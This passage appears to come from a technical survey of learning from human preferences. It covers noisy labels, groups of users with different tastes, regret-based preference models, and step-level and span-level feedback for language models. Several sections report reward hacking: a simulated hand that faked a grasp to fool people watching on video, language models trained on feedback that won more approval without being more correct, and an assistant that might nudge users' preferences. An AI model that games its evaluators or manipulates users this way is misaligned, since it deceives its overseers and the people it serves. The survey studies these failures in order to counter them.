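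Errors on similar clips did less damage on average, and on Walker RIME performed much better with them than with random errors once 30% or more of the labels were wrong. Li and colleagues explain that similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them distorts the reward model only slightly. Errors that depended on effort were also easier to handle than random ones on Walker, perhaps because the wrong labels shared a pattern that the model could learn.

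Across three tasks with 10% of labels wrong, errors that depended on the clip lowered RIME's return more than random errors did in 20 of 24 comparisons, though many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between the five runs. Results were more mixed at higher error rates. Li and colleagues also used the correct labels to design errors meant to get past RIME's filter, but on Walker these did less harm than random errors.

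Using the filter could also give worse results than not filtering. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, PEBBLE and two others. RIME did not come first in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. The study tested no other filter, because the code for a newer one was not available, so the results don't show that every filter would do poorly.

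To see whether such errors occur naturally, Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, as teachers. The smallest model got 46% of its comparisons wrong on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. An agent trained on its answers still learned to balance the pole fairly well, but an agent trained with the same share of random errors failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, even the largest model got 30% wrong, and no agent learned the task. The researchers left tests with human teachers to future work.

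### When people want different things

Some labels that look wrong are sincere answers from people with different tastes. Suppose 60 trainers always prefer the short route through the mark and 40 always prefer the detour. A single reward model fits these labels best if it predicts a 60% chance that a trainer will prefer the short route, which means assigning that route a total reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The agent maximises reward, so it always takes the short route, and the 40 trainers who prefer the detour never get it. With a 50 to 50 split, the model would assign both routes the same reward, and the agent's choice would depend on chance variation in training.

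The labels also don't record how strongly people feel. The 60 might save only two moves, which they would hardly notice, while the 40 might be sending the robot across with a tray of full glasses.

A filter for slips can make this worse. If 95% of trainers prefer the short route, the model learns to predict that answer with 95% probability, and each minority label has a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. That is above the threshold of 2.85 in the grid example, so RIME would leave the minority's labels out. The model would then become more certain of the majority's answer, and RIME might eventually reverse the minority's labels.

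Training a separate reward model for each person avoids the averaging, but most people give too few labels to train one. Testing a separate policy for every user is also expensive. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) gives the example of powered leg supports, which US regulators treat as medical devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation. The paper's method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one reward model and one policy for each.

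The users in PREC rate single clips as good or bad instead of comparing two. The method works as follows:

1. It trains a shared network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the state changes after each action. Wrong labels can't affect this stage.
2. It calculates how well each group's reward model explains each user's ratings, and assigns the user to the group whose model explains them best.
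3. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' ratings, and gives everyone else's ratings a small weight so that a group with few members doesn't learn from too little data.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then trains a policy for each group.

In step 2, PREC multiplies the probabilities that a group's model gives to a user's ratings. Suppose one group's model gives each rating a probability of 0.8 and another's gives each 0.4. After three ratings the products are 0.512 and 0.064, so if both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the first is 89%. After ten ratings it is 99.9%. A few mistaken ratings don't change the assignment, because the others outweigh them.

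Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 30 scripted users for each. Users cared about the same three qualities, such as upright posture and energy use, but weighted them differently, and each rated only 50 or 100 clips. The researchers measured the average satisfaction of all users, the average for the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is uneven. With perfect labels, PREC with three or five groups beat both a single shared model and a separate model for each user on all three measures. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels using versions of the labeling flaws simulated in B-Pref.

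PREC also sorted users more accurately than methods that first modelled each person separately. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 out of 1 for how well the groups matched users' real tastes. The best alternative scored 0.27, although the researchers had given it the three qualities that users cared about. With only two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

PREC has not yet been tested with real people, whose tastes may not reduce to three qualities. Whoever deploys the robot also has to choose the number of groups. Someone whose tastes fit none of the groups still gets a policy made for other people.

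### Errors that the agent learns to exploit

When OpenAI announced the work with Christiano and colleagues in 2017, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts on video, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. In response, the researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

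An untrained hand would rarely end up in that position, so a random sample of early clips would contain almost no such errors. But training pushes an agent towards behaviour the reward model overrates, so an error that affects one clip in a thousand at the start can affect most clips by the end.

Suppose the pillar on the grid is two moves from the start and the goal is six. Trainers think a robot behind the pillar has reached the goal, so the reward model learns to give 10 for both. Stopping at the pillar then earns 10 − 2 = 8 and reaching the goal earns 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent learns to stop at the pillar.

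None of the methods for handling other errors helps here, because the trainers all make the same mistake. There are no disagreeing groups to separate. RIME would keep their labels because they fit the reward model well. Choosing questions by disagreement between reward models would skip these clips, since the models all predict the same answer. Collecting feedback throughout training stopped the endless rallies in Pong, but here it would only add more labels with the same mistake.

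Researchers later found that training language models on human feedback can similarly raise the share of answers that people approve without raising the share that are correct. Higher approval is harmless if people begin to recognise correct answers they used to reject, but it is a problem if they accept more wrong answers. Measuring the effect therefore requires an independent check of which answers are correct.

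People can correct an exploit if they can see it. In the PEBBLE experiments, the walking robot earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward while using only one leg. After Lee and colleagues made 200 comparisons, it walked on both legs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turned this kind of repair into a general method, Preference-Based Reward Repair.

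The method adds a learned correction, g, to an engineer's reward function. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward, and a person then compares that policy's episodes with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. If the new policy has learned to exploit the reward, the person sees the exploit next to more ordinary behaviour. The method then fits g to all the comparisons so far and starts the next round.

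Many corrections would explain the same answers, so the method prefers small ones that remove undeserved reward. It minimises

preference loss + λ₁ · A + λ₂ · B

The preference loss is Christiano and colleagues' loss, applied to whole episodes. A is the average squared correction on pairs that the engineer's reward already ranks as the person does. B is the average squared correction to the preferred episode in the other pairs. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, in case the engineer's reward is wrong in some other way.

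Suppose an engineer's reward for the grid gives 3 points each time the robot enters a green cell beside its route. In an episode of 20 moves, the robot can step in and out ten times and earn 30 − 20 = 10, while the ordinary six-move route to the goal earns 4. The trainer prefers the ordinary route. Raising the rewards along that route would fit this preference, but B penalises that, so the method lowers the reward for the green cell instead.

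Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, on a set of tasks known for this kind of exploit, their method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. A scripted teacher generated the labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true reward, so misleading appearances could not affect them.

With a human teacher, the method would correct the engineer's mistakes but could still learn from the teacher's. A touch-sensor reward for the simulated hand would have scored the fake grasp as a failure. But people fooled by the video would have preferred the fake grasp to an obvious miss, and the method would have learned a correction that overrode the sensor's correct score.

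## What a preference between two clips means, 2022 to 2026

A label can also look wrong because the algorithm makes a false assumption about what the person was judging. Suppose the grid trainer watches two clips that start in the cell just before the mark. In the first, the robot drives through the mark and out the other side, for a partial return of −7. In the second, it turns round and makes two moves away from the goal, for a partial return of −2. If the trainer picks the first clip, an algorithm that compares partial returns will treat the label as a bad mistake, and a filter like RIME's may leave it out. But the trainer may have preferred the first clip because the robot ended up next to the goal.

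Nearly all the methods that followed Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare partial returns. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people instead compare regret, the return a segment loses compared with acting optimally.

### Two formulas for the same choice

Both models turn a difference between two clips into a probability with the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns, the partial-return model is the Bradley–Terry formula from 2017:

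P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(R₁ − R₂)

For the regret model, let V\*(s) be the value of a state under an optimal policy, and Q\*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Then

regret = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σₜ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

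If every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out, leaving

regret = V\*(first state) − [R + V\*(last state)]

The regret model therefore includes the partial return, but it also counts how good the robot's position was at the start and at the end. On the grid, the cell before the mark is worth 5, because the best route from there goes round the mark in five moves. Three clips of two moves from that cell compare as follows:

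| What the robot does | Partial return | Value of the last cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts round the mark, towards the goal | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Turns back, away from the goal | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| Drives through the mark | −7 | 9 | 3 |

The first two clips have the same partial return, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each half the time, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the move towards the goal. For the two clips at the start of this section, the partial-return model gives a 0.7% chance that the trainer will prefer driving through the mark, and the regret model gives 73%.

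Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a speeding car. In one clip, the car heads for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the partial-return model ranks the first clip higher, even though the car in it is about to crash.

When chance affects the outcome, regret depends on the decision, not the result. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer a clip of someone keeping their money to one of someone buying a winning ticket. People may not always judge that way. The model also assumes that they can recognise optimal behaviour. COACH, by contrast, treats feedback as an advantage over the agent's current policy, so the standard for judging an action changes as the agent improves.

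### What perfect labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues first asked what an algorithm could learn if people followed each preference model exactly and labelled every possible pair of segments of a given length any number of times. They call a model identifiable if every reward function that best fits those labels has the same optimal policies as the true one. The reward values don't have to match, since doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

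The regret model is identifiable for any segment length, as long as people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time. Segments with only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the highest-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state, which is enough to define an optimal policy.

The partial-return model can fail in three situations. The first is when people never make errors. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is above 10. But a person who always picks the higher reward will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the win is 9 or 11. Occasional errors would help because people err more often when two rewards are close, so the error rate shows how far apart the rewards are.

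The second case is when episodes can vary in length, because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Under the regret model, if shifting that level changes which actions are optimal, it also changes which clips people should prefer.

When each segment is a single step, the labels contain no information about the discount factor, which can determine the best policy. This applies to most work on language models, because that work treats a whole answer as one step.

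These results describe the information in ideal labels, so they don't show how people choose. Researchers can also avoid some of the failures, for example by keeping episodes at a fixed length.

### Testing the models on people

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices by recruiting people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins were worth 1 and roadblocks cost 1. The researchers taught participants these values as sums of money and let them drive the van before they judged any clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

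They measured how well each model predicted labels it had not been fitted to, using the same cross-entropy loss as in reward learning. The regret model predicted better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. The two models' losses correspond to giving the recorded answer a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, so neither came close to predicting every choice. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position had improved more.

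The team then trained policies on the labels, which is harder with the regret model because V\* depends on the reward function that the algorithm is still learning. Solving the whole task again after every small change to that function would take too long, so the researchers prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how much of each feature every policy would collect from each state. On the grid, with the start four moves from the goal, one stored policy might make four moves and cross one mark, while another makes six moves and crosses none. With a mark penalty of 5, their returns are 1 and 4, and the algorithm takes the higher one, 4, as its estimate of V\*. If the estimated penalty falls to 1, the returns become 5 and 4, and the estimate changes to 5 without any new training. The actual method uses a smooth version of this maximum.

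When the researchers divided the labels into sets of about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, defined as those that closed at least 90% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour. With sets of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced such policies more often. It also did better on 100 randomly generated maps where each model learned from labels it had generated.

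The partial-return model did this well only with a second batch of labels, which the researchers had collected to help it and which included pairs where one clip ended early. If one clip has three moves and the other two, adding a constant to every reward changes the difference between their totals, so these labels help to fix the overall level of the rewards. Without the second batch, policies from the partial-return model did worse than random behaviour.

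The best route was hard to see from most cells in the delivery task, so the task wasn't an easy test for the regret model. But all the human labels were about one small map, and the labelers had just learned exactly what everything on it was worth.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for why methods based on partial return work as well as they do, even if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step in each clip and put the difference between the two totals into the same formula. An algorithm that assumes partial return but is trained on regret-based labels therefore learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, A\*, and uses it as a reward.

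This mistake does little harm when A\* is exact. On the grid, every best move would earn 0, a move away from the goal −2 and a move into the mark −3. The robot could collect at most 0 from any cell, and only by making the best move every time. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, whatever the discount factor. Learning also becomes easier, because each reward immediately shows whether the last move was right.

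Some errors in a learned estimate, however, can make the robot move in loops. Suppose the estimate is 3 too high everywhere, so a move towards the goal earns +3 and a move away earns +1. The predicted preferences between clips of equal length don't change, but a robot that maximises its total reward can gain 4 each time it steps forward and back. This is the positive reward cycle that trainers' praise caused in earlier experiments. The robot can avoid it by taking the action with the highest estimate in each cell, as TAMER does, without adding up future rewards. Knox and colleagues recommend this approach, which also saves the computation that reinforcement learning would need.

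They apply the same idea to chatbots. The usual training method learns a reward from people's comparisons of answers, then chooses each answer as if nothing later in the conversation mattered. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which is hard to justify in a conversation with several turns. If the learned function is an advantage instead of a reward, it already includes each answer's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the answer with the highest score is correct.

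### Training the policy without a reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed the separate advantage function as well. They used a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. If α is the weight of that bonus, the optimal policy π\* satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

This means that a policy's own probabilities can stand in for the advantages in the regret model:

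P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(α Σ log π(a | s) in clip 1 − α Σ log π(a | s) in clip 2)

Training adjusts the policy by ordinary supervised learning until these predictions fit the labels. The method needs no reward model or estimate of V\*.

Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two moves. The policy gives a probability of 0.8 to each move in the first clip, which goes towards the goal, and 0.1 to each move in the second, which goes away from it. The predicted probability that the trainer prefers the first clip is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.1²), or about 98%. If the trainer picks the second clip, training makes the moves in that clip more likely relative to those in the first.

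The prediction depends only on the ratio between the clips' probabilities, though. Halving all four probabilities would leave the prediction at 98%, so the labels alone don't keep the policy close to the behaviour that people judged good.

### Changing how people choose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the model instead. They didn't want to change what people valued, only how they used those values to compare two clips. They tried three changes, mostly with the delivery van:

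- Showing the quantities: the screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret. Nobody told participants to use the numbers.
- Training: participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. While they labelled, the question on the screen also named that quantity.
- Rewording the question: instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage choices by partial return, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage choices by regret.

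The table shows how often people's labels matched an error-free version of the model that the researchers were aiming for:

| Change | Target model | Control group | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantities | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same task | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
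| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the quantities worked for both models, but it requires the true reward function, which would make the labels unnecessary. Training people is more practical. The researchers tested whether the effect of training carried over by training people on the van and then having them judge a spaceship on a grid with different rewards. The effect carried over for partial return but not for regret.

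Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second task tired people out. In the spaceship test, the regret group found it harder to concentrate than the partial-return group and rated themselves worse at the calculation, but they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8). The control group's labels already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Teaching people to estimate regret by intuition might work better than teaching them to calculate it.

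Rewording the question had a clear effect only for partial return. In a further test, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. Again, asking about decision-making made no reliable difference. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider the result of the clip and the van's final position, but it made their labels fit the regret model better.

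Labels that matched the model more closely didn't always produce better policies. On the van task, people trained to use partial return gave labels that matched the partial-return model much better, but the policies learned from those labels were worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the model's problems with identifiability. When people were trained to use regret, the policies improved, even in the spaceship test, where the labels matched the regret model no better than before.

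The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment. Even so, the control groups' labels fitted regret better than partial return in all four comparisons in the table, which supports the 2022 result.

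### When the person doesn't know the best policy

Regret compares behaviour with the optimal policy, which the person may not know. For example, a trainer might know the seven-move route round the mark but have overlooked the five-move one. If the trainer sees only the robot's first steps along each route, they may think the robot on the shorter route has gone the wrong way. An algorithm that assumes preferences reflect regret would then learn to avoid the better route.

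Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raise this objection in *SP3O* and propose a less demanding model, in which the person only has to estimate how the policy they are watching would continue. If a robot is moving steadily towards the goal, the person can expect it to keep doing so without knowing whether a better route exists. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) had proposed a related model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that also doesn't require the person to assume optimal behaviour.

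For a segment of L steps, let R be the discounted reward from all but the last step, and Q̂ the person's estimate of what the current policy will collect from the last step onwards. The predicted choice is

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic([R₁ + γᴸ⁻¹Q̂₁] − [R₂ + γᴸ⁻¹Q̂₂])

This formula doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so it can favour a clip just because the robot started in a good place. Suppose one clip shows a robot three moves from the goal taking a step back, and another shows a robot ten moves from the goal taking a step forward. If both would then take the shortest path, their undiscounted expected totals are 5 and 0. The formula gives a 99% chance that people will prefer the step back, while the regret model gives an 88% chance that they will prefer the step forward.

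SP3O changes the policy directly from these comparisons. In each round, it does the following:

1. It runs the current policy and cuts the episodes into segments.
2. It asks for several judgements of each pair and calculates the share p that prefer the first segment.
3. It reverses the logistic formula to estimate how much better the first segment was: D = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 40 of 50 judgements favour the first segment, D is about 1.4.
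4. It makes the actions in the first segment more likely if D is positive and less likely if D is negative, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.

Differences between starting positions average out over many pairs, although they make the estimate less precise.

The length of the segments involves a trade-off. Short segments depend heavily on the person's guess about the future. Longer ones reduce that dependence, but people can judge fewer of them in the same viewing time. If people watch N steps in total and their guesses are wrong by at most ν, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

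(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

As L increases, the first part grows and the second shrinks. In a simulated running task, the best length increased when the judge could watch more steps, as the formula implies.

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that need no reward model, on three simulated robots. In the longest episodes, SP3O with the best of three segment lengths beat the other methods on every robot. The researchers also trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using single sentences as segments. On that task, SP3O did better than one of the two alternatives and about as well as the other.

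No people took part. In the robot tests, a program calculated the preferences from the true reward and used what the robot did next as its estimate of the future. The tests therefore don't show whether people can make such estimates. They also used far more judgements than people could supply. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, each update would involve 900 pairs with 50 judgements each. That is 4.5 million judgements over 100 updates, compared with the 5,500 human labels for an Atari game in 2017. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only situations where feedback is easy to get.

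### Which step made the clip better

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) also assume that people judge by advantage, but they address the problem that a label on a clip constrains only the total advantage of its steps. For the robot that drives through the mark, the correct values are −3 for entering it and 0 for leaving. But −1.5 for each move, or 0 for entering and −3 for leaving, would explain the label equally well because the total is the same. A method that updates the policy one step at a time may therefore penalise the wrong move.

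PAWS avoids relying on those separate values. It learns from recorded behaviour in three steps:

1. It trains an advantage function on the labels, using the sum over each segment.
2. It gives each recorded segment a weight of exp(A / λ), where A is the segment's total advantage and λ is a positive number.
3. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with every action in a segment counting by that segment's weight.

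The number λ controls how selective the imitation is. The three grid clips have advantages of 0, −4 and −3. With λ = 1, their weights are 1, 0.02 and 0.05, so the policy copies almost only the first clip. With λ = 4, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.47. PAWS chooses λ by setting the effective number of segments, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a segment's weight. This number is about 1.1 for λ = 1 and 2.5 for λ = 4.

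The researchers tested PAWS on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, and the labels came from the best of them. Average success rates were:

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Best of the earlier methods tested | 50.1% | 73.5% |
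| PAWS, simpler network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

Updating on whole segments accounted for much of the gain. With 500 labels, the same advantage function gave 67% success when the researchers applied it one step at a time. In another test, success fell from 78% to 64% when they trained the function on 64-step segments but updated the policy on 8-step pieces.

Ten people other than the authors also labelled 50 pairs for each of two tasks. On door opening, PAWS succeeded 86% of the time with the simpler network and 82% with a larger one, compared with 77% for the next best method and 74% for cloning. On button pressing, the two versions scored 56% and 57%, too close to the next best method's 55% to show a difference. The labels for the main test came from a policy that already performed well, so PAWS doesn't resolve the objection that people may not know the best behaviour.

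Giving every action in a segment the same weight works well when the segment is good or bad throughout, but Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when good and bad actions are mixed. In the clip of the robot driving through the mark, only the first move was a mistake, but PAWS reduces the weight of both. If the trainer added a reason to the label, such as that the robot shouldn't have entered the mark, the algorithm could lower the value of that move and leave the next one unchanged. Giving a reason takes the trainer longer than pressing a key, and the software has to match the reason to the right step.

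## Marking the faulty part of a language model's output, 2022 to 2026

People judging written text can highlight the words that each of their reasons applies to. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models on such highlights, on judgments of single reasoning steps, and on rewritten passages. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people read two answers to the same question, highlight every passage they like or dislike, and give a reason for each highlight. They choose the better answer only after marking both.

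### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The episode ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

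In training on human preferences, people usually compare whole answers, and a reward model gives each answer a single score. The last token receives that score as its reward, and every earlier token receives 0. An answer has perhaps a hundred tokens, so credit assignment, or working out which tokens raised or lowered the score, is hard.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. Its first sentence wrongly claims that boiling takes longer there, and its second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature. A single score of −0.35 doesn't distinguish between the two sentences. With rewards for each part, the first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, a total of −0.2. The second gets +0.3 and +0.5, a total of +0.8, and the whole answer gets another +0.3 for completeness.

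Spreading a reward over an answer can help even if the total stays the same. Wu and colleagues trained a model to continue web text without becoming toxic. All the rewards came from Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human ratings, so nobody marked the model's own sentences. One version of the model received a single reward at the end of the text, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in the toxicity score that the sentence caused. If a sentence raised the score from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward for that sentence was −0.5. The totals of the two kinds of reward over a whole text differ only by a constant.

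The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. This score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward at the end of each continuation, and 0.081 after training with a reward after each sentence. But the same classifier gave both the rewards and the final scores, and the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version.

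### Marking the steps of a solution

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each step of a model's written solution to a maths problem as one action. They showed people the problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers used this one judgement to label the whole solution, marking every earlier step "correct" and that step and all later ones "incorrect".

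They then trained a reward model to predict these labels, so that it could score solutions nobody had marked. Researchers call this a process reward model, as opposed to an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer was right.

If a reward model judges each step separately, the probability that the whole solution is right is the product of the probabilities for its steps. In one problem from the study, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must find how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 a day, then claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, the right answer. Suppose the reward model gives these three steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95. The product is 0.09, compared with 0.73 for a solution whose three steps each get 0.9. The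 second step gives the solution a low score, although a check of the final answer would accept it.

Each label for Uesato and colleagues' reward model covered all the steps so far. The score after the last step was therefore the score for the whole solution, without multiplying the scores for individual steps.

The scores had two uses. In the simpler one, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the software added up the scores of the solutions that shared a final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. In the other, the language model wrote 96 candidates for each next step, the software kept the one with the highest score, and the model then trained on the solutions built this way. Each step counted as a separate episode, so it received no reward for what happened later, much as TAMER's agent ignores future reward.

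Uesato and colleagues see a possible safety benefit in having people judge each action by itself. An assistant that maximises users' overall satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. With separate judgements, a later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the earlier action's reward. The experiments didn't test this idea because maths problems offer no opportunity for such manipulation.

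### Why two early studies seemed to disagree

Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems from a set called GSM8K. They compared ways of choosing among the 96 solutions, all written by a model that had learned to imitate human solutions:

| How the software chose | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
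| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two reward models differed by about nine of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The language model also did no better when trained with the step scores, getting 12.9% of the answers wrong, compared with 12.7% when trained with the outcome scores.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that labeling each step of a solution worked significantly better than labeling only its outcome. They used 800,000 human step labels, about 80 times as many as an earlier study, and chose which solutions people would label instead of sampling them at random. Their problems came from MATH, a harder set than the earlier study used, and their best model solved 78% of a representative sample of them.

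The difference may be due partly to the amount of data and partly to the problems themselves. In grade-school maths a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so labels for final answers already provide much of the information in step labels. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but it agreed with those only 77% of the time and with the human step labels 85% of the time. They suspected that recognising a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and they cautioned that this might not hold outside maths. Longer, harder problems also have more steps that could have caused a wrong answer.

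The studies' findings also conflict less than their headline results suggest, because Uesato and colleagues found a benefit when they looked at the reasoning. They gave one model five worked examples in its prompt and trained it only on whether its final answers were right. With majority voting, 19.8% of its right answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated human solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3%.

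Despite their success on MATH, existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, according to a 2024 finding cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). They also did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

### Marking sentences by type of error

A long factual answer has no single result to check and can be wrong in several ways at once. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues had a model answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Fifteen workers who had passed a test marked one answer to each of 2,853 training questions. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, as well as facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and they noted missing information.

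The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model judged parts of sentences, the factual model judged sentences, and the completeness model judged the whole answer. The reward for the token at time t was

rₜ = Σₖ wₖRₖ − β log(P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ))

Here Rₖ is the score from reward model k. It counts only if token t ends a part that this model scores. For relevance and facts, the score is +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. P is the current policy and P₀ is the policy before this training. The last term keeps the text fluent by penalising movement away from P₀.

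The same workers also compared pairs of whole answers, so that the researchers could train a second model on these comparisons in the usual way. Marking and comparing each took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer from scratch takes about 15. People then judged both models on 200 test questions. The model trained on marks made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of the comparisons and lost 24.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

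The three rewards also conflicted with each other. When the researchers removed the relevance model, answers grew from an average of 102 tokens to 179 and copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual model, the language model stopped using the passages and made things up. Increasing the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers shorter, but also less factual and less complete. A developer who uses separate marks must therefore decide how much each type of error matters.

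### Rewriting the faulty words

A mark shows where an error is, but not what the text should have been. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people rewrite the faulty parts of about 1,400 answers from a model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The most common errors were about objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%).

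Two independently written answers differ in style and wording as well as accuracy, so a model trained to prefer the more accurate one may instead learn to prefer its style or wording. A corrected answer differs from the original only where someone found a fault. Yu and colleagues treat the original and corrected answers as a preference pair, with the corrected one preferred.

They train the policy on these labels with a variant of direct preference optimisation. Like contrastive preference learning, this method uses the policy's own probabilities and needs no separate reward model. It also compares them with the probabilities of a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training:

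P(corrected version preferred) = logistic(β[log π(y₁) − log π₀(y₁)] − β[log π(y₂) − log π₀(y₂)])

Here y₁ is the corrected answer, y₂ the original, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and β a constant. Normally log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in y, so every token counts equally. Yu and colleagues replace it with

(1/N) · [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(changed tokens)]

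where γ is greater than 1 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones. (This γ is a weight, not a discount factor.) Dividing by N stops long answers from getting higher scores because of their length.

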